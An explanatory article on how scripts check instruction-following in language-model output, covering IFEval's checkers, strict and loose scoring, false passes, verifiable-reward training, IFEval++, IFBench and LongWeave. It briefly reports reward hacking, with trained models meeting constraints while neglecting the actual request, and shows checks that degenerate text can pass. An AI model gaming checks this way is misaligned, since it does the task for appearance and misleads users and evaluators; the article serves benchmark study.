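# Rule-based verifiers for free-form text: what scripts can check, and what they miss

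## What is a rule-based verifier?

A rule-based verifier is a program that checks by fixed rules whether text from a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) has a required property. The property may be a certain length, a valid file format, a heading in the right place or the absence of a certain word. Someone writes the rule beforehand, and the same text always gets the same verdict. Researchers use these programs to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and developers use them to train models.

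A script can check a sum by comparing the model's answer with the one right answer. It can't check free-form text, such as a letter or a summary, this way because many different versions could be good. It can still test whether the text meets particular conditions that the user set.

### Requests and constraints

Most prompts of this kind combine a request, which says what the user wants to know or have written, with one or more constraints, which are conditions the response must meet. In one prompt from Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of a widely used benchmark, the request is for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli. The three constraints are that the response must be at least 300 words long, contain no commas and have at least three highlighted sections.

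A verifier is a function v(c, y), where c is a constraint and y is the response. It returns 1 if y satisfies c and 0 if it does not. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation, with one verifier per constraint, and averages the results, so a response that meets three of four constraints scores 0.75. The user's request, x, is not an input to the function, so the verifier can only check the conditions attached to the request.

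The definition also describes an ideal that real verifiers can fall short of. A constraint is written in natural language, and a programmer translates it into a script. Most problems with verifiers arise when the script doesn't check exactly what the constraint means.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop asks a model for a notice about a new desk lamp. The notice must have exactly 50 words, name the price of $99 and contain no exclamation mark. Three short checks cover the constraints:

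```
length_ok  =  (number of pieces after splitting the text at spaces) == 50
price_ok   =  the text contains 99 as a separate number
mark_ok    =  the text does not contain "!"
```

The model returns this:

> The Alder desk lamp goes on sale on Monday for $99. It has three brightness levels, a folding arm and a two-year guarantee. Stock is limited in the first week, so order early! Shops in Denver and Boulder will have a few on display for anyone who wants to look.

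Splitting the notice at the spaces gives 50 pieces, so the first check returns 1. The second finds the 99 after the dollar sign and also returns 1. The third returns 0 because of the exclamation mark in "order early!". The average is two thirds, though a scheme that gives credit only when every constraint holds would score the notice 0. If a full stop replaced the exclamation mark, the notice would pass all three checks. The number 99 typed fifty times with spaces in between would also pass, because none of the checks tests whether the text is about lamps.

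### The checking tools, from weakest to strongest

Checking for the exclamation mark needs only string matching, which tests whether one exact sequence of characters occurs inside another. Words are harder to check. In DataRobot's *Instruction following*, a piece of evaluation code, the check for a required phrase converts both the phrase and the response to lower case, then tests whether the response contains the phrase. This check ignores capitalization. It also ignores word boundaries, so a response that must include "art" passes if it includes "start".

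Regular expressions deal with that problem. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) develop one for the English word "the". Their first pattern, the bare word, misses "The" at the start of a sentence. Allowing a capital or small "t" fixes this, but the pattern still matches inside "other" and "there". The final version adds \b, which marks a word boundary, on both sides. Similarly, \b99\b matches the 99 in "$99" but not the one in "299", which is roughly what the lamp notice needs. The pattern still describes only characters, so it also matches the 99 in "99 bottles".

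Before a script can count words, the programmer must decide what counts as a word. Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence that has 16 words, or 18 if punctuation marks count, and a Chinese sentence that has three words by one standard and five by another. The lamp notice has 50 words if a script splits it at spaces, but 51 if the script counts unbroken runs of letters and digits, because "two-year" becomes two words. The notice passes under the first count and fails under the second. Careless splitting can produce much larger errors. In Vassar College's *Assignment 1*, a programming exercise, a simple splitter finds "alice" 221 times in a book where the word occurs 398 times, because it treats a word with a comma attached as a different word. A script that counts sentences must also handle abbreviations, since the full stop in "Dr." does not end a sentence but the one in "Inc." sometimes does.

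A parser converts a string into a structure. The *Glossary* in the documentation for ESLint, a popular JavaScript tool, shows the code "1 + 2" as a small tree, with the addition at the top and the two numbers beneath it. If the text breaks the grammar of its format, the parser reports an error, which can be enough to fail the response on a constraint such as "answer in JSON" (a format for data with named fields). If the text does parse, a script can check its contents more precisely. It can look up the "price" field and test whether it holds 99, where a regular expression would only find a 99 somewhere in the text. In Markdown, the plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type, a parser can tell a heading from a line of code that also begins with #.

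Linters apply a set of rules to a text, usually after parsing it, and list every violation. The rules range from trivial to fairly deep. Flake8, a linter for Python, can check the length of a line, but it can also find unused imports, which are libraries that the code loads and never uses. To do that, it has to relate distant parts of a file. Vale checks prose against a style guide written as rules. One example rule flags "Vale cli" and "vale-cli" and suggests "Vale CLI" instead. The rule is little more than a short regular expression, but Vale also parses the text, so it can skip code snippets.

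All of these tools examine a text without running it, which programmers call static analysis. Dynamic analysis runs the text. Unit tests feed inputs to a program and compare its outputs with the right ones, a proof checker can go through the steps of a formal proof, and a simulator can play out a series of moves in a game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists all three among the domains where automatic checking works. Running a text gives stronger evidence than inspecting its characters, but most writing, such as a letter of condolence, can't be run. The strongest tools therefore apply to the fewest responses, since string matching works on any text, parsing needs a text with a formal grammar, and a simulator needs a text that it can carry out.

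### Scripts, human graders and LLM judges

A script, a person or another model can grade free-form text. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google (2023) considered the alternatives to a script in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced IFEval, the benchmark that became the standard example of script-based checking. They called human grading expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, and argued that grading by a model depends on that model being correct, which nobody can guarantee. They also pointed out that some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", have no clear standard. They therefore included only instructions that a "simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can check.

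An LLM judge is an ordinary large language model (LLM) with a grading prompt. In *CIFE* (2025), a code benchmark, the judge receives an instruction, a list of constraints and a response, and returns a true-or-false verdict on each constraint with a brief reason. Yoon and colleagues use a looser prompt, and their judge gives a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the response meets the constraints.

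Scripts are far cheaper than either kind of grader. Counting words takes a tiny fraction of a second, while each verdict from a judge requires running a language model. In one experiment, Yoon and colleagues used a judge with 30 billion parameters to train models with at most 8 billion. Scripts are also more repeatable. A judge can give the same response a different score on a second run, and two judges can disagree. Weak graders are less of a concern than they were in 2023, because current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that Zhou and colleagues tested. But judges still cost more than scripts, and results still depend on which judge is used. Yoon and colleagues cite both problems in 2026.

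Scripts cannot reliably check every kind of constraint. *VerIF* (2025) compared checking by code with checking by a language model, and found code more accurate on "hard" constraints, such as length and keywords, and the model more accurate on "soft" ones, which need interpretation. Benchmark designers usually leave the soft ones out. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) collected constraints from people who use language models, added some of their own, and kept only those they could easily check with a short Python function. They acknowledge that users also set constraints that software cannot easily check. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence that a model follows the constraints a script can check, but the model may not follow the others as well.

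### False passes and false fails

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts a response that breaks the constraint, and a false fail rejects one that meets it. The price check for the lamp can make both. "Available in 99 colors" passes because it contains a separate 99, though it gives no price. "Ninety-nine dollars" gives the price but fails. The programmer might tighten the rule to require a dollar sign, with the pattern \$99\b. The sentence about colors then fails, but so does "99 dollars", and "$99,000" passes because the pattern treats the comma as the end of the number. Jurafsky and Martin call reducing the two kinds of error "antagonistic" efforts. A stricter pattern tends to reject more good responses, and a looser one tends to accept more bad ones.

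Formatting often causes false fails. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may bold the sentence by putting Markdown asterisks around it, and a plain string comparison then rejects an ending that a human reader would accept. They acknowledge that very few instructions are completely verifiable, since there are always edge cases.

The usual names for these errors invite confusion. In papers on verifiers a "positive" is a pass, so a false positive is a response that should have failed. In linting a "positive" is a reported violation, so a false positive is a complaint about text that was fine. The same words refer to opposite mistakes:

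| Error | Name in papers on verifiers | Name in linting |
|---|---|---|
| False pass: the tool misses a real violation | false positive | false negative |
| False fail: the tool objects to a correct text | false negative | false positive |

golangci-lint's *False Positives*, a manual page for a linting tool, warns that "false positives are inevitable", meaning unjustified complaints. If a benchmark requires a clean linter report, each of these complaints becomes a false fail. Toolmakers have good reason to keep them rare, since developers lose time over every one, and Google deploys only analysis tools that produce them at a low rate. But keeping them rare probably means missing more violations. That may be a sensible trade-off for a programmer at work, but it is less obviously right for a benchmark, where each missed violation is a false pass.

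### Verifiers as a training signal

Developers can also use the verdict as a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, a verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less so. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The established method at the time scored answers with a reward model, a second network that learns from human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function that gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Training maximizes the average of v − β·KL, where v is the reward, KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems, and the other half had IFEval-type constraints.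 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the lack of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR, which it says can fail only when an incorrect answer passes the check. That is a large exception for free-form text. A false pass adds one undeserved mark on a benchmark, but in training it makes similar answers more likely. Even accurate verdicts reward only meeting the constraint, and Yoon and colleagues found that models trained this way met more constraints but answered the requests less well.

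## How does a script check a writing instruction?

IFEval is a good example of how a script checks an instruction such as "write at least 400 words", because Google published both the prompts and the scoring code. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints, drawn from 25 types that Zhou and colleagues chose because they seemed easy to verify or common in practice.

| Group | Constraints |
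|---|---|
| Keywords | include given words; use a word N times; avoid given words; use a letter N times |
| Language | write the whole response in a given language |
| Length | number of words; number of sentences; number of paragraphs; number of paragraphs plus the first word of one of them |
| Content | add a postscript; include at least N placeholders such as [address] |
| Format | exactly N bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; one of several set answers; at least N highlighted sections; N labelled sections; JSON |
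| Combination | repeat the request before answering; give two different responses |
| Capitals | all capitals; all lowercase; a certain number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | finish with a given phrase; put the whole response in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | no commas |

People do ask for some of these things, such as word limits and banned words. Others, such as using the letter "t" four times, are probably on the list mainly because a program can check them.

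### Making the prompts

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with making prompts by simply attaching a few constraints to a request such as "write an essay". The constraints might conflict, as when a prompt requires both five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. And if every prompt used the same wording, a high score might only mean that a model could handle that wording.

They therefore worked in four steps. First, they attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base prompt. Next, they used few-shot prompting, in which a language model sees a few worked examples before doing a task, to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They used the same technique to reword the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

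IFEval's prompts can be reworded for variety without making the constraints harder to check, because the script doesn't have to interpret the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a blog post about sleeping well, "with at least 400 words", which comes with a separate record, {"relation": "at least", "num_words": 400}. The model responds to the prompt, and the script checks the response against the record. A lookup table in the released code, *instructions registry*, connects each constraint's name to the right checker. The verdict can be right only if the prompt's wording and the record mean the same thing, and in a few IFEval prompts they don't.

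### Four checkers

The logic of most checkers is short. Four of them work roughly like this:

```
keyword frequency   n = times the keyword occurs, ignoring capitals
                    "at least N": pass if n >= N
                    "less than N": pass if n < N

word count          n = number of words in the response
                    "at least N": pass if n >= N
                    "less than N": pass if n < N

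JSON format         remove any code marks around the response
                    pass if a JSON parser finds no error in the rest

end phrase          trim the spaces at both ends, ignore capitals
                    pass if the response ends with the phrase
```

Google Research's *instructions test* is a file of small cases that programmers use to test the checkers. In one case, "keyword, Keyword, KEYWORD" counts as three uses of the same word, with or without an asterisk in front of each. The check for banned words is more careful than the simple string matching in DataRobot's code because it looks for whole words. A text about a "Generative Pre-trained Transformer" therefore passes even if "gene" and "transform" are banned.

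For the word count, the tests include a sentence that begins "d3sCRi7 lArge lAnguagE M0del". It has seven words, including the number 20, and passes a limit of "less than 8", so a word doesn't have to be in a dictionary or even contain letters. The tests use only two comparisons, "at least" and "less than", so "at most 50 words" has to become "less than 51". A constraint such as "around 450 words" is harder to translate because someone must decide how far from 450 the count can be.

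The JSON check runs the response through a parser. Some IFEval prompts allow the model to put Markdown code marks around its answer, so the checker has to remove these before parsing. One missing bracket fails the whole response, however good the rest is. But the parser tests only syntax, so a model could pass without creating any named fields. For example, the number 7 is valid JSON by itself, and so is the word "yes" in double quotation marks.

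The end-phrase check compares only the last characters of a response with the required phrase, so the phrase doesn't need to be a sentence of its own. In one test, the required ending is "This is the end." and the checker accepts a response that finishes with "I am required to say that this is the end." A response that contains the right phrase but then continues with "Paris is cool." fails.

The programmers had to settle many edge cases like these. Their decisions are reasonable, but another programmer could have decided differently. They let a postscript start in the middle of a line, relaxing an earlier rule, according to a comment in the test file. They also accept "P. S." with a space. A title may stand at the end of the text, but it can't be split across two lines. When the model must give two different responses, two identical ones fail. When it must choose one of several set answers,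 "My answer is no." passes even with two more sentences after it.

context_bench's *IFEvalChecker*, a separate program for scoring IFEval, shows how much this can matter. It requires a set answer to match exactly, with nothing after it. For bullet points it tests for at least N, though the original constraint says exactly N. For a response in capital letters only, it tests whether each word starts with a capital, so "Every Word Is Capitalized." would pass. It supports 19 of the 25 types and counts any type it doesn't recognize as met. One of the missing types is highlighted sections, which the prompt about Raymond III from Inspect Evals requires. A summary with no highlighting at all could therefore get full marks. Two published IFEval scores are comparable only if they come from the same checkers.

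### From verdicts to scores

IFEval reports two kinds of accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the percentage of individual constraints that the responses meet. Suppose a model gets one prompt with a single constraint and another with three, and misses only one of the three. Its prompt-level accuracy is 50%, because only one of its two responses meets every constraint. Its instruction-level accuracy is 75%, because it met three of the four constraints.

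Prompt-level accuracy falls quickly as a prompt adds constraints. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will meet every constraint in a three-constraint prompt only 73% of the time. This is one reason to be careful when comparing scores across benchmarks, since some have far more constraints per prompt than others. *LIFT* (2026) describes a benchmark, MOSAIC, with up to 20 constraints per prompt.

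Both kinds of accuracy also come in a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring tries to forgive harmless additions, such as bold type or an opening line like "Sure, here it is:". It uses three transformations:

- remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic type
- remove the first line
- remove the last line

A script can apply any combination of these, including none, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each response. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. In the notation for verifiers, with T₁ to T₈ for the eight combinations, the loose verdict is

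v_loose(c, y) = max over t of v(c, T_t(y)).

The unchanged response is one of the eight, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

Loose scoring corrects false fails, such as the email with the bolded "P.S. I do like the cake". The strict check fails this email because two asterisks follow the required phrase. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the email, four of which have no asterisks, so the email passes.

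But the same method can produce false passes. Suppose the notice about the desk lamp may have at most 50 words, and the model writes a headline of 8 words, a paragraph of 43 and a last line of 4. The notice has 55 words, so it breaks the constraint. These are the counts after removing lines:

| Version of the notice | Words | At most 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55 | fail |
| Without the first line | 47 | pass |
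| Without the last line | 51 | fail |
| Without either line | 43 | pass |

Removing asterisks changes none of the counts, so the other four versions give the same results. The notice passes under loose scoring because the script removed its headline. Most people would probably agree that a first line like "Sure, here is your notice" shouldn't count, but the script can't distinguish that kind of line from a headline.

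The error can be much larger than five words. Google Research's scoring code treats everything up to a line break as one line, and models usually write a whole paragraph without a break. If a response has three paragraphs of 60, 45 and 60 words, its total is 165 words. Loose scoring can remove the first and last paragraphs, which leaves 45 words, so the response passes a limit of 50. Loose scoring can't help a response that is too short, because removing lines never adds words.

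The code also tests each constraint separately against all eight versions. Suppose the lamp notice must also have a title in double angle brackets, and the title is in the headline. The complete notice passes the title check, and the version without its first line passes the word count. The whole prompt then counts as passed, although no single version meets both constraints. A comment in the code describes the loose test as "an upper bound for following instructions", which seems right.

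The difference was small for the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

For GPT-4, loose scoring changed 13 of 541 prompts from fail to pass. Some of these were probably fair corrections and others false passes, but the totals don't separate them. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Dong and colleagues use prompt-level strict accuracy and note that the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 did the same.

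### Why the scores rose

GPT-4 passed 416 of IFEval's 541 prompts (76.9%) in 2023. By 2025, GPT-5 scored 95.9% in tests by Dong and colleagues. They had first corrected some faulty test cases, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but most of the improvement must be real. In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues noted that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Researchers still use IFEval to compare training methods, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) does, but it can no longer separate the best models very well.

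It is less clear whether the models got better at following constraints in general or at following these 25 types in particular. According to Pyatkin and colleagues, developers most often improved a model's score by generating training data for that purpose. The developers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, combined artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's list. *Tulu 3* used constraints of the same kind for half of its RLVR prompts.

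Researchers can investigate this by keeping the constraint types and varying the prompts, or by writing new types that the models were not trained on.

### Varying the prompts: IFEval++

Dong and colleagues began with word limits. They took 48 suitable prompts from IFEval and replaced the limit in each with every multiple of ten from 50 to 800, phrased as "at least", "at most" and "around". This gave 48 × 76 × 3 = 10,944 prompts, which they ran through Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

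The model's results were unstable when the numbers in the instructions changed. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make it fail many prompts, even though any response that meets the first limit also meets the second. "Around" was the hardest of the three wordings, and the larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable.

IFEval++ extends the idea to the whole benchmark, with ten prompts for each of the 541 test cases: the original and nine variants written by a language model. Three variants reword the prompt. Three add a constraint, such as a blank line between paragraphs, that the model being tested should follow but the script doesn't check. The last three change the details, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or change the task if there is no number to adjust. To catch faulty variants, GPT-5-mini compared each prompt with the scoring code. In a trial with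 3,000 deliberately flawed cases, it caught 2,997.

The metric is reliable@k. For a group of k related prompts, it is 1 if the model passes all of them and 0 if it fails any. The benchmark's score, reliable@10, is the percentage of the 541 groups in which all ten responses pass. These are four of the 46 models:

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
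| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The drops are relative, so GPT-5's 18.3% drop is a loss of 17.5 percentage points. Some loss is inevitable, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures tended to fall in the same groups. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that small changes confuse the models.

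Dong and colleagues provide better evidence by running each original IFEval prompt ten times. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passed all ten runs for 85.6% of the prompts, but passed all ten variants for only 71.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. Changing the prompt reduced reliability more than chance did, even though only the repeated runs used random sampling.

Rewording seems to cause fewer failures than adding a constraint. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, but only 86.5% when the variants added a constraint. An extra constraint also makes the task harder, so some of these failures may reflect difficulty more than unreliability.

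The losses also varied greatly by constraint type. Across six models, average accuracy on prompts that required a title was 99.1%, and reliable@10 was 96.0%. For responses in capital letters only, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. They were 92.5% and 56.8% for JSON, and 89.7% and 63.3% for word counts. Dong and colleagues suspect tokenization is the cause. A script can easily count words or detect lowercase letters, but a model processes text in tokens, chunks that may be shorter than a word. The number of tokens therefore doesn't directly give the number of words, and a model may also have trouble recognizing which tokens contain lowercase letters.

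A developer can use this difference to improve the output by having the model write several responses and a script select one that passes. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open model in the study, did with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 attempts. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the script used the benchmark's own checkers. An ordinary user's prompt doesn't come with a record of its constraints, so a language model would first have to extract them.

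### New constraints: IFBench

IFEval++ still uses the original 25 types. Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to know whether models could follow constraints they had not trained on, so they wrote 58 new ones for IFBench. The constraints fall into seven groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | use at least N different coordinating conjunctions |
| Ratio | write two statements for every question |
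| Words | use only words whose lengths are prime numbers |
| Sentence | make each sentence exactly N words longer than the one before |
| Format | nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Copy | copy the words between two given positions in the prompt |
| Custom | produce seven rows of comma-separated data under five given headings |

The requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers used only prompts left out of its public release, so a model could not have seen the requests and constraints together in its training data. People checked that each constraint suited its request, since a constraint about code doesn't fit a request for a summary. Pyatkin and colleagues say the benchmark has 300 prompts, though *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) gives 294. The benchmark uses strict and loose scoring, as IFEval does.

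Some of the new constraints are hard for a model to follow but easy for a script to check. To check that every word has a prime number of letters, a script splits the text into words and counts the letters in each. "The red fox" passes, and "the blue fox" fails because "blue" has four letters. Other constraints depend on grammar or pronunciation. One requires the response to start with a verb, but "book" can be a verb or a noun. Another requires words to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, which English spelling doesn't reliably show. To check these, a script needs a dictionary or a language-processing tool, which can make mistakes.

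Structured output, such as a table of data, is easier for a script to check. One IFBench prompt requires seven rows of comma-separated data with the headings ID, Country, City, Year and Count. A parser can split the response into rows and fields, check the headings and count the rows. Another prompt requires tabs between the fields and double quotation marks around each, which a parser can also check. But these checks miss errors in the data itself, such as a row with "Paris" under Country and "France" under City.

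In IFBench's second setting, the model sees a request and an answer to it, then gets an instruction to rewrite the answer to meet a constraint. This can be much easier than answering the request and meeting the constraint at once. One version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on constraints, scored 71.7% when it rewrote an answer and 45.9% when it did both at once.

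The first results, in July 2025, were far below those on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored under 50%. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints but not the general skill.

The gap alone doesn't establish this, because the researchers deliberately chose challenging constraints, and a model might fail to write in prime-length words because it is difficult. Their training experiments are more convincing. In one, they trained models to obey a limit on the number of sentences, among other constraints, and varied the numbers in the training prompts. When tested on limits of 1 to 20 sentences, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 did worse than one trained on limits of 1 to 20. Both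 models were given the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

The researchers also wrote 29 training constraints, called IFTrain, and used them with IFEval's 25 in RLVR. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although some of the trained models' answers met the constraints while neglecting the request. Changing how many of IFEval's constraint types were included in training affected the IFEval score much more than the IFBench score. Training on a constraint type evidently helps most with that type, and although training on a greater variety also helps with new types, the IFBench score remains far below the IFEval score.

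The training constraints in IFTrain and the test constraints in IFBench partly overlap. Both sets include a constraint, worded almost identically, that puts a given keyword at a certain position in a certain sentence. Both also ask for palindromes, though IFTrain asks for one and IFBench for ten. This overlap could have helped the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained, but it doesn't affect the low scores of models released before IFTrain.

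IFBench's 58 constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can now train on them as they did on IFEval's. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* still treated IFBench as the harder of the two benchmarks in August 2026. But a recent model's high score on IFBench, like one on IFEval, may reflect training on the benchmark's constraint types, unless its developers can show that they kept those types out of the training data.

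## How are position, order and sequence checked?

IFEval's word count gives the same result whatever order the words are in, but order matters in many texts. The steps of a recipe must come in sequence, and a table must have each value in the right row. A placement check tests whether an item is at a required index, paragraph or step. To check a whole sequence, a script needs the correct sequence to compare with the response, and working that out by hand for thousands of long texts would be slow. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long responses, avoids this by using a script to create each task and its answer together.

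### Building the task backwards

Benchmark designers often start with some material, such as a report, and then extract a checklist of things that a good response should contain. Xiao and colleagues consider this error-prone and hard to control, so they work in the opposite direction:

(X, C, V) = f(θ), where θ is a random sample from Θ

Θ is the range of possible settings, such as the number of steps in a process, and θ is one choice from that range. The script f uses θ to produce the source material X, the constraint C and the verifier V. In most of LongWeave's tasks, V is the right answer, and a separate scoring function checks the response against it.

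A script can choose the rules of a simple machine and a string of inputs, run the machine and save every step. The prompt gives the model the rules and the inputs but not the steps. Nobody has to work out the answer afterwards, though the script could still have a bug or the prompt could be unclear.

LongWeave has seven tasks:

| Task | What the model must do | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Code fixing | repair Python code that breaks style rules | scripts and an LLM judge |
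| Biography | turn a list of facts into a life story | LLM judge |
| Sales report | answer questions about a table of transactions | LLM judge |
| News article | include given statements in a newspaper's style | LLM judge |
| Dictionary | put a given entry at a given index | script alone |
| State machine | write out every step of a process | script alone |
| Paragraph reordering | restore the order of a shuffled text | script alone |

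Two of the tasks use material that scripts didn't generate. GPT-4o wrote the statements for the news articles, and the paragraphs to reorder come from existing documents.

Each task has versions with target lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, with 200 samples each, so every model writes 5,600 responses. The scripts add very little time. In a timing test, Llama 3.1 8B took 129 to 193 seconds to write one dictionary, while each of the three scripted checks took a hundredth of a second or less.

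### An entry at index 12

A Python dictionary is a list of keys with a value for each. One LongWeave prompt requires a dictionary of 20 entries, with a given pair at index 12. The model has to make up the other 19 pairs, in which each key must be a random string of 32 capital letters and underscores, and each value a random string of 32 lowercase letters and digits.

The task has an existence score, a position score and a length score. Xiao and colleagues don't give formulas for these, but a simple version might work like this:

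```
entries    =  the response, parsed into a list of key-value pairs
existence  =  1 if the required pair is in entries, otherwise 0
position   =  1 if entries[12] is the required pair, otherwise 0
length     =  1 if there are 20 entries, less if there are more or fewer
```

A Python dictionary keeps its entries in order but doesn't number them, as a contributor explains in *How do you insert an item into a dictionary (in python 3.7.2)?*, a discussion on python.org. You can't ask Python for the 43rd entry, because "it doesn't have a 43rd entry". A script that checks an entry's position must therefore convert the dictionary into a list and number the entries itself.

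Neither the prompt nor the paper specifies whether the numbering starts at 0. A model asked for a Python dictionary could reasonably count from 0, as Python lists do, which would make index 12 the thirteenth entry. A model that counts from 1 would put the pair twelfth. The simple position score above gives one of these answers full marks and the other nothing, even if the model counted correctly in both cases. Adding "counting from 0" to the prompt would solve the problem, and the prompt for paragraph reordering already specifies that its numbers start from 0.

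The dictionary prompt also contradicts itself about quotation marks. It shows the entries in single quotes but requires a string that `json.loads()`, Python's JSON parser, can read without errors. JSON allows only double quotes, so a model that copies the format in the prompt would fail a strict JSON check. The paper doesn't say how the checker handles this. A checker could parse the string with `ast.literal_eval()`, a Python function that accepts both kinds of quotes. It could also replace the single quotes with double quotes before parsing, which is safe here because the keys and values can't contain single quotes.

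If the checker is strict, the score partly reflects which of two conflicting instructions a model tends to follow. That might help explain why Qwen2.5-72B scored 18.84% on this task, slightly below the 20.82% of the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Other explanations are possible, such as differences in response length.

If a model uses the same key for its third and fifth entries, Python's JSON parser keeps only one of them. The parsed dictionary then has 19 entries, and the required pair moves from index 12 to index 11. A script that counted entries in the original text would find the pair in the right place. Neither method can verify that a key is random, since 32 copies of the letter A have the right length and use only permitted characters.

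### Combining the scores

LongWeave combines a task's scores with a harmonic mean, which for n scores s₁ to sₙ is

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

Suppose a model puts the required pair at index 12 but continues to 200 entries when it should have stopped at 20. It might score 1 for existence, 1 for position and 0.1 for length. The ordinary average is 0.7, which looks fairly good. The harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 10) = 0.25. Xiao and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a model can't make up for a bad score in one area with good scores in others.

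If any score is 0, the harmonic mean is 0. This makes sense when every condition is essential, but it makes a checker's mistakes more damaging. A disagreement about where counting starts could give a perfect dictionary a score of 0, while an ordinary average would still give it two thirds.

The final score also depends on whether a script combines the scores for each response or first averages each score over all the responses. Suppose two dictionaries both contain the required pair, but only one has it in the right place. Leaving length aside, their harmonic means are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the script averages first, existence is 1 and position is 0.5, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.67. The paper describes each task's final score only as the harmonic mean of its parts, without specifying which method it uses.

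### One early slip in a state machine

A state machine is a process that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to fixed rules. In the example that Xiao and colleagues give, the machine starts in state S0 and reads a string of 55 digits. This table gives the next state:

| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | S0 | S1 | S2 |
| S1 | S1 | S2 | S0 |
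| S2 | S2 | S0 | S1 |

For each digit, the model writes a line with the current state, the input, the next state and an output signal, which in this example is the number of the next state. The script compares these lines with the correct ones. The score, called the step match ratio, is the share of steps that match.

The digits begin 2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0. Suppose the model misreads the table once, at the third step, and then applies it correctly:

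| Step | Input | Correct next state | Model's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | S2 | S2 |
| 2 | 0 | S2 | S2 |
| 3 | 2 | S1 | S0 |
| 4 | 0 | S1 | S0 |
| 5 | 1 | S2 | S1 |
| 6 | 1 | S0 | S2 |
| 7 | 2 | S2 | S1 |
| 8 | 0 | S2 | S1 |

The model used the table correctly in seven of the eight steps, but only two steps match, so it scores 25%. If it had made the same mistake at the eighth step, it would have scored 87.5%. The step match ratio therefore depends heavily on when the first mistake happens.

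In this example, each input moves the machine forward by that number of states, returning to S0 after S2, so a model that is one state behind stays one state behind unless another mistake corrects it. With other tables, a mistake might matter less. If the input 0 always sent the machine to S0, for instance, the model would return to the correct state at the next 0.

A script could instead test each line against the table, starting from the state the model itself had reached. The model would then score seven out of eight. This score would better measure how often the model misapplies a rule, though the step match ratio is better for judging whether anyone could use the result.

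Small chances of error add up over many steps, as they do over many constraints in one prompt. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right has a 58% chance of completing 55 steps without an error, and about a 1% chance of completing 440. LongWeave's longer versions have more steps, so scores on them would probably be lower even if the model were just as accurate at each step.
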